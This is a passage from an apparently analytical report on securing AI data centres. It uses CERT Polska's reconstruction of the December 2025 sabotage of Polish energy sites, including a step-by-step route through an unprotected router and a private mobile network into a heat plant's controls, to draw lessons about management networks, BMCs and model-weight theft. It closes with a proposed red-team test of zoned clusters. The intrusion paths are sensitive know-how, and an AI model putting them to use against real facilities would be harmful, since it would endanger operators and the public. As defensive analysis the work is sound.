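On December 29, 2025, attackers sabotaged at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms. They also attacked a large combined heat and power plant, a smaller one and a manufacturer. *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026), from Poland's national response team, CERT Polska, explains that one device at each wind or solar site served as both firewall and VPN gateway. The device accepted logins from the internet without multi-factor authentication.

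Many sites had divided their networks into virtual networks, but the attackers had administrator rights on the device that separated them. They probably used those rights to get an account with access to every part of the network, and could have created one if necessary. They then disabled controllers and communication equipment, much of which still had its factory password. The sites lost contact with the grid operators but kept generating electricity.

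Small differences between devices limited the damage. The sabotage was at least partly automated. It attacked the devices in each network segment in order of address and stopped if it failed on one. Display computers survived where their administrator password differed from the usual one.

At the large heat and power plant, software designed to destroy data was already running on more than 100 machines when security software detected changes to decoy files and stopped it. The attackers also used a remote console to boot a server into their own operating system and overwrite its disks. An intruder could do much the same through a BMC in an AI facility.

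The smaller plant's own firewall resisted the attackers' login attempts, but they had already found a way behind it. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) reconstructs the route:

1. The attackers took over the firewall at a wind farm.
2. Behind it they found a cellular router that connected the site to the grid operator. The operator required control messages to use a serial link, but had set no rules for the router's administration port, which was connected to the firewall's network.
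3. Through the router, they entered the grid operator's private mobile network, where any device could contact any other.
4. On that network they found a controller at the heat and power plant that still had its factory password.
5. Through the controller, they reached the plant's control network. They explored it for a week, then stopped the steam turbine and the water treatment system.

The plant's operators restored it quickly, and the 50,000 residents it serves kept their heat. Staff at first blamed contractors working on site. CERT Polska knew of no earlier attack that used a private mobile network in this way. It recommends that plants block direct traffic between devices on such networks. It also recommends trusting these networks no more than a corporate network connection, or no more than the internet if the plant cannot check their security.

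The private mobile network closely resembles an undivided management network in an AI facility. Both connect equipment in many places, and operators can easily trust both because outsiders cannot reach them directly. If any device on the management network can contact any other, an intruder who controls a neglected power unit in one rack can try passwords on the BMCs.

Attackers can also disrupt operations without taking over a boundary device. Bohigas-Daranas and colleagues describe a 2019 attack on the US renewable energy company sPower that repeatedly restarted its internet-facing firewalls. The company's control links went down for more than 12 hours, although no customers lost power. A similar attack on an AI facility's gateway would stop its public service, but training could continue if it did not depend on that gateway.

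### Causes that recur

Most of the causes in these cases have a counterpart in an AI facility:

| Cause | Industrial cases | Counterpart in an AI facility |
|---|---|---|
| Remote access with only a password | Ukraine, Poland | Logins by researchers, administrators and equipment vendors |
| Factory or shared passwords | Poland | BMCs, power units and cooling controllers |
| Forgotten or uncounted links | Colonial, Poland | Old vendor tools, management ports on switches |
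| Weak or hijacked boundary devices | Triton, Poland | Firewalls, the AI gateway, the InfiniBand subnet manager |
| Trusted files from outside | Stuxnet | Software packages, firmware, contractors' laptops |
| Dependence on business systems | Colonial | Identity service or job submission on the office network |

Remote access is probably the most serious of these for an AI company, because its researchers log in every day and many work from home. A plant, by contrast, can switch off a vendor's connection between visits. Default passwords should be easier to change in a new facility, because the operator can do it during installation. But outside contractors often install the power and cooling controls, and they may use the same password at several sites.

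The cases are less informative about theft, because most of the attackers wanted to stop or damage something, and the controllers they attacked held nothing as large or valuable as model weights. They do show how patient intruders can be. The attackers in Ukraine had access for more than six months before they cut the power, and the Triton attackers were in the corporate network for at least a year before they reached the safety controllers. Intruders who stayed unnoticed that long could copy 2 TB through a 1 Mbit/s link, which takes 185 days.

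### Boundaries that held

Public accounts mostly describe attacks that got past the defenses. If a firewall stops an intruder, the owner may never notice and has little reason to publish a report. The share of victims that had zones is therefore weak evidence of whether zones work.

Suppose 900 plants have good boundaries and 1% of them suffer a serious attack, while 100 plants have no boundaries and 10% of them suffer one. That would make nine victims with boundaries and ten without, so nearly half of the published cases would involve a plant with good boundaries, even though boundaries had cut the risk by a factor of ten.

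Vardhan and colleagues surveyed 69 high-impact incidents from 2010 to 2025, using academic papers, government reports and security companies' publications. They conclude that most documented attacks on industrial controls begin in business systems and move inward. This supports placing a strong boundary between business systems and industrial controls, but their survey also lacks a comparison group of plants that escaped such incidents.

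Vardhan and colleagues also cite records from Dragos, which sells industrial security products. In 2023 and 2024, attackers most often entered the networks Dragos catalogued through known flaws in remote access equipment. A security company mainly sees its own customers and the incidents it helps investigate, so its figures may not represent plants in general. The Polish attacks began at the same kind of equipment, which makes the finding more credible.

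CERT Polska also asked organizations with private mobile networks how they had configured them. It found that networks where any device could contact any other were common in Poland, but it gives neither the number of organizations nor a percentage. The survey also cannot show how much risk separating the devices would remove.

### Evidence from AI clusters

None of the tests on AI networks discussed so far compares a zoned cluster with an unzoned one under attack. Juniper measured speed but did not test whether an intruder could cross between virtual networks, and Wang and colleagues tested only attacks meant to slow other customers down. The case for zoning AI clusters therefore rests on reasoning and on experience from other kinds of network.

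An AI company could run such a comparison on a small scale by building two test clusters with the same software, dividing only one into zones, and storing a worthless model of realistic size in each. Hired attackers would start with the same stolen researcher password in each cluster and try to copy the model out. The company would record how many attempts succeeded, how long they took, when its security staff noticed them, and how much the zones slowed training.

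The company will need more attempts if the zones make less difference. If attackers succeeded 80% of the time without zones and 40% with them, about 20 attempts on each cluster would give the company an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If zones only reduced the success rate to 60%, the company would need about 80 attempts on each. A different team should attack each cluster, or each team should attack both in random order, because a team that has explored one will know the layout of the other.
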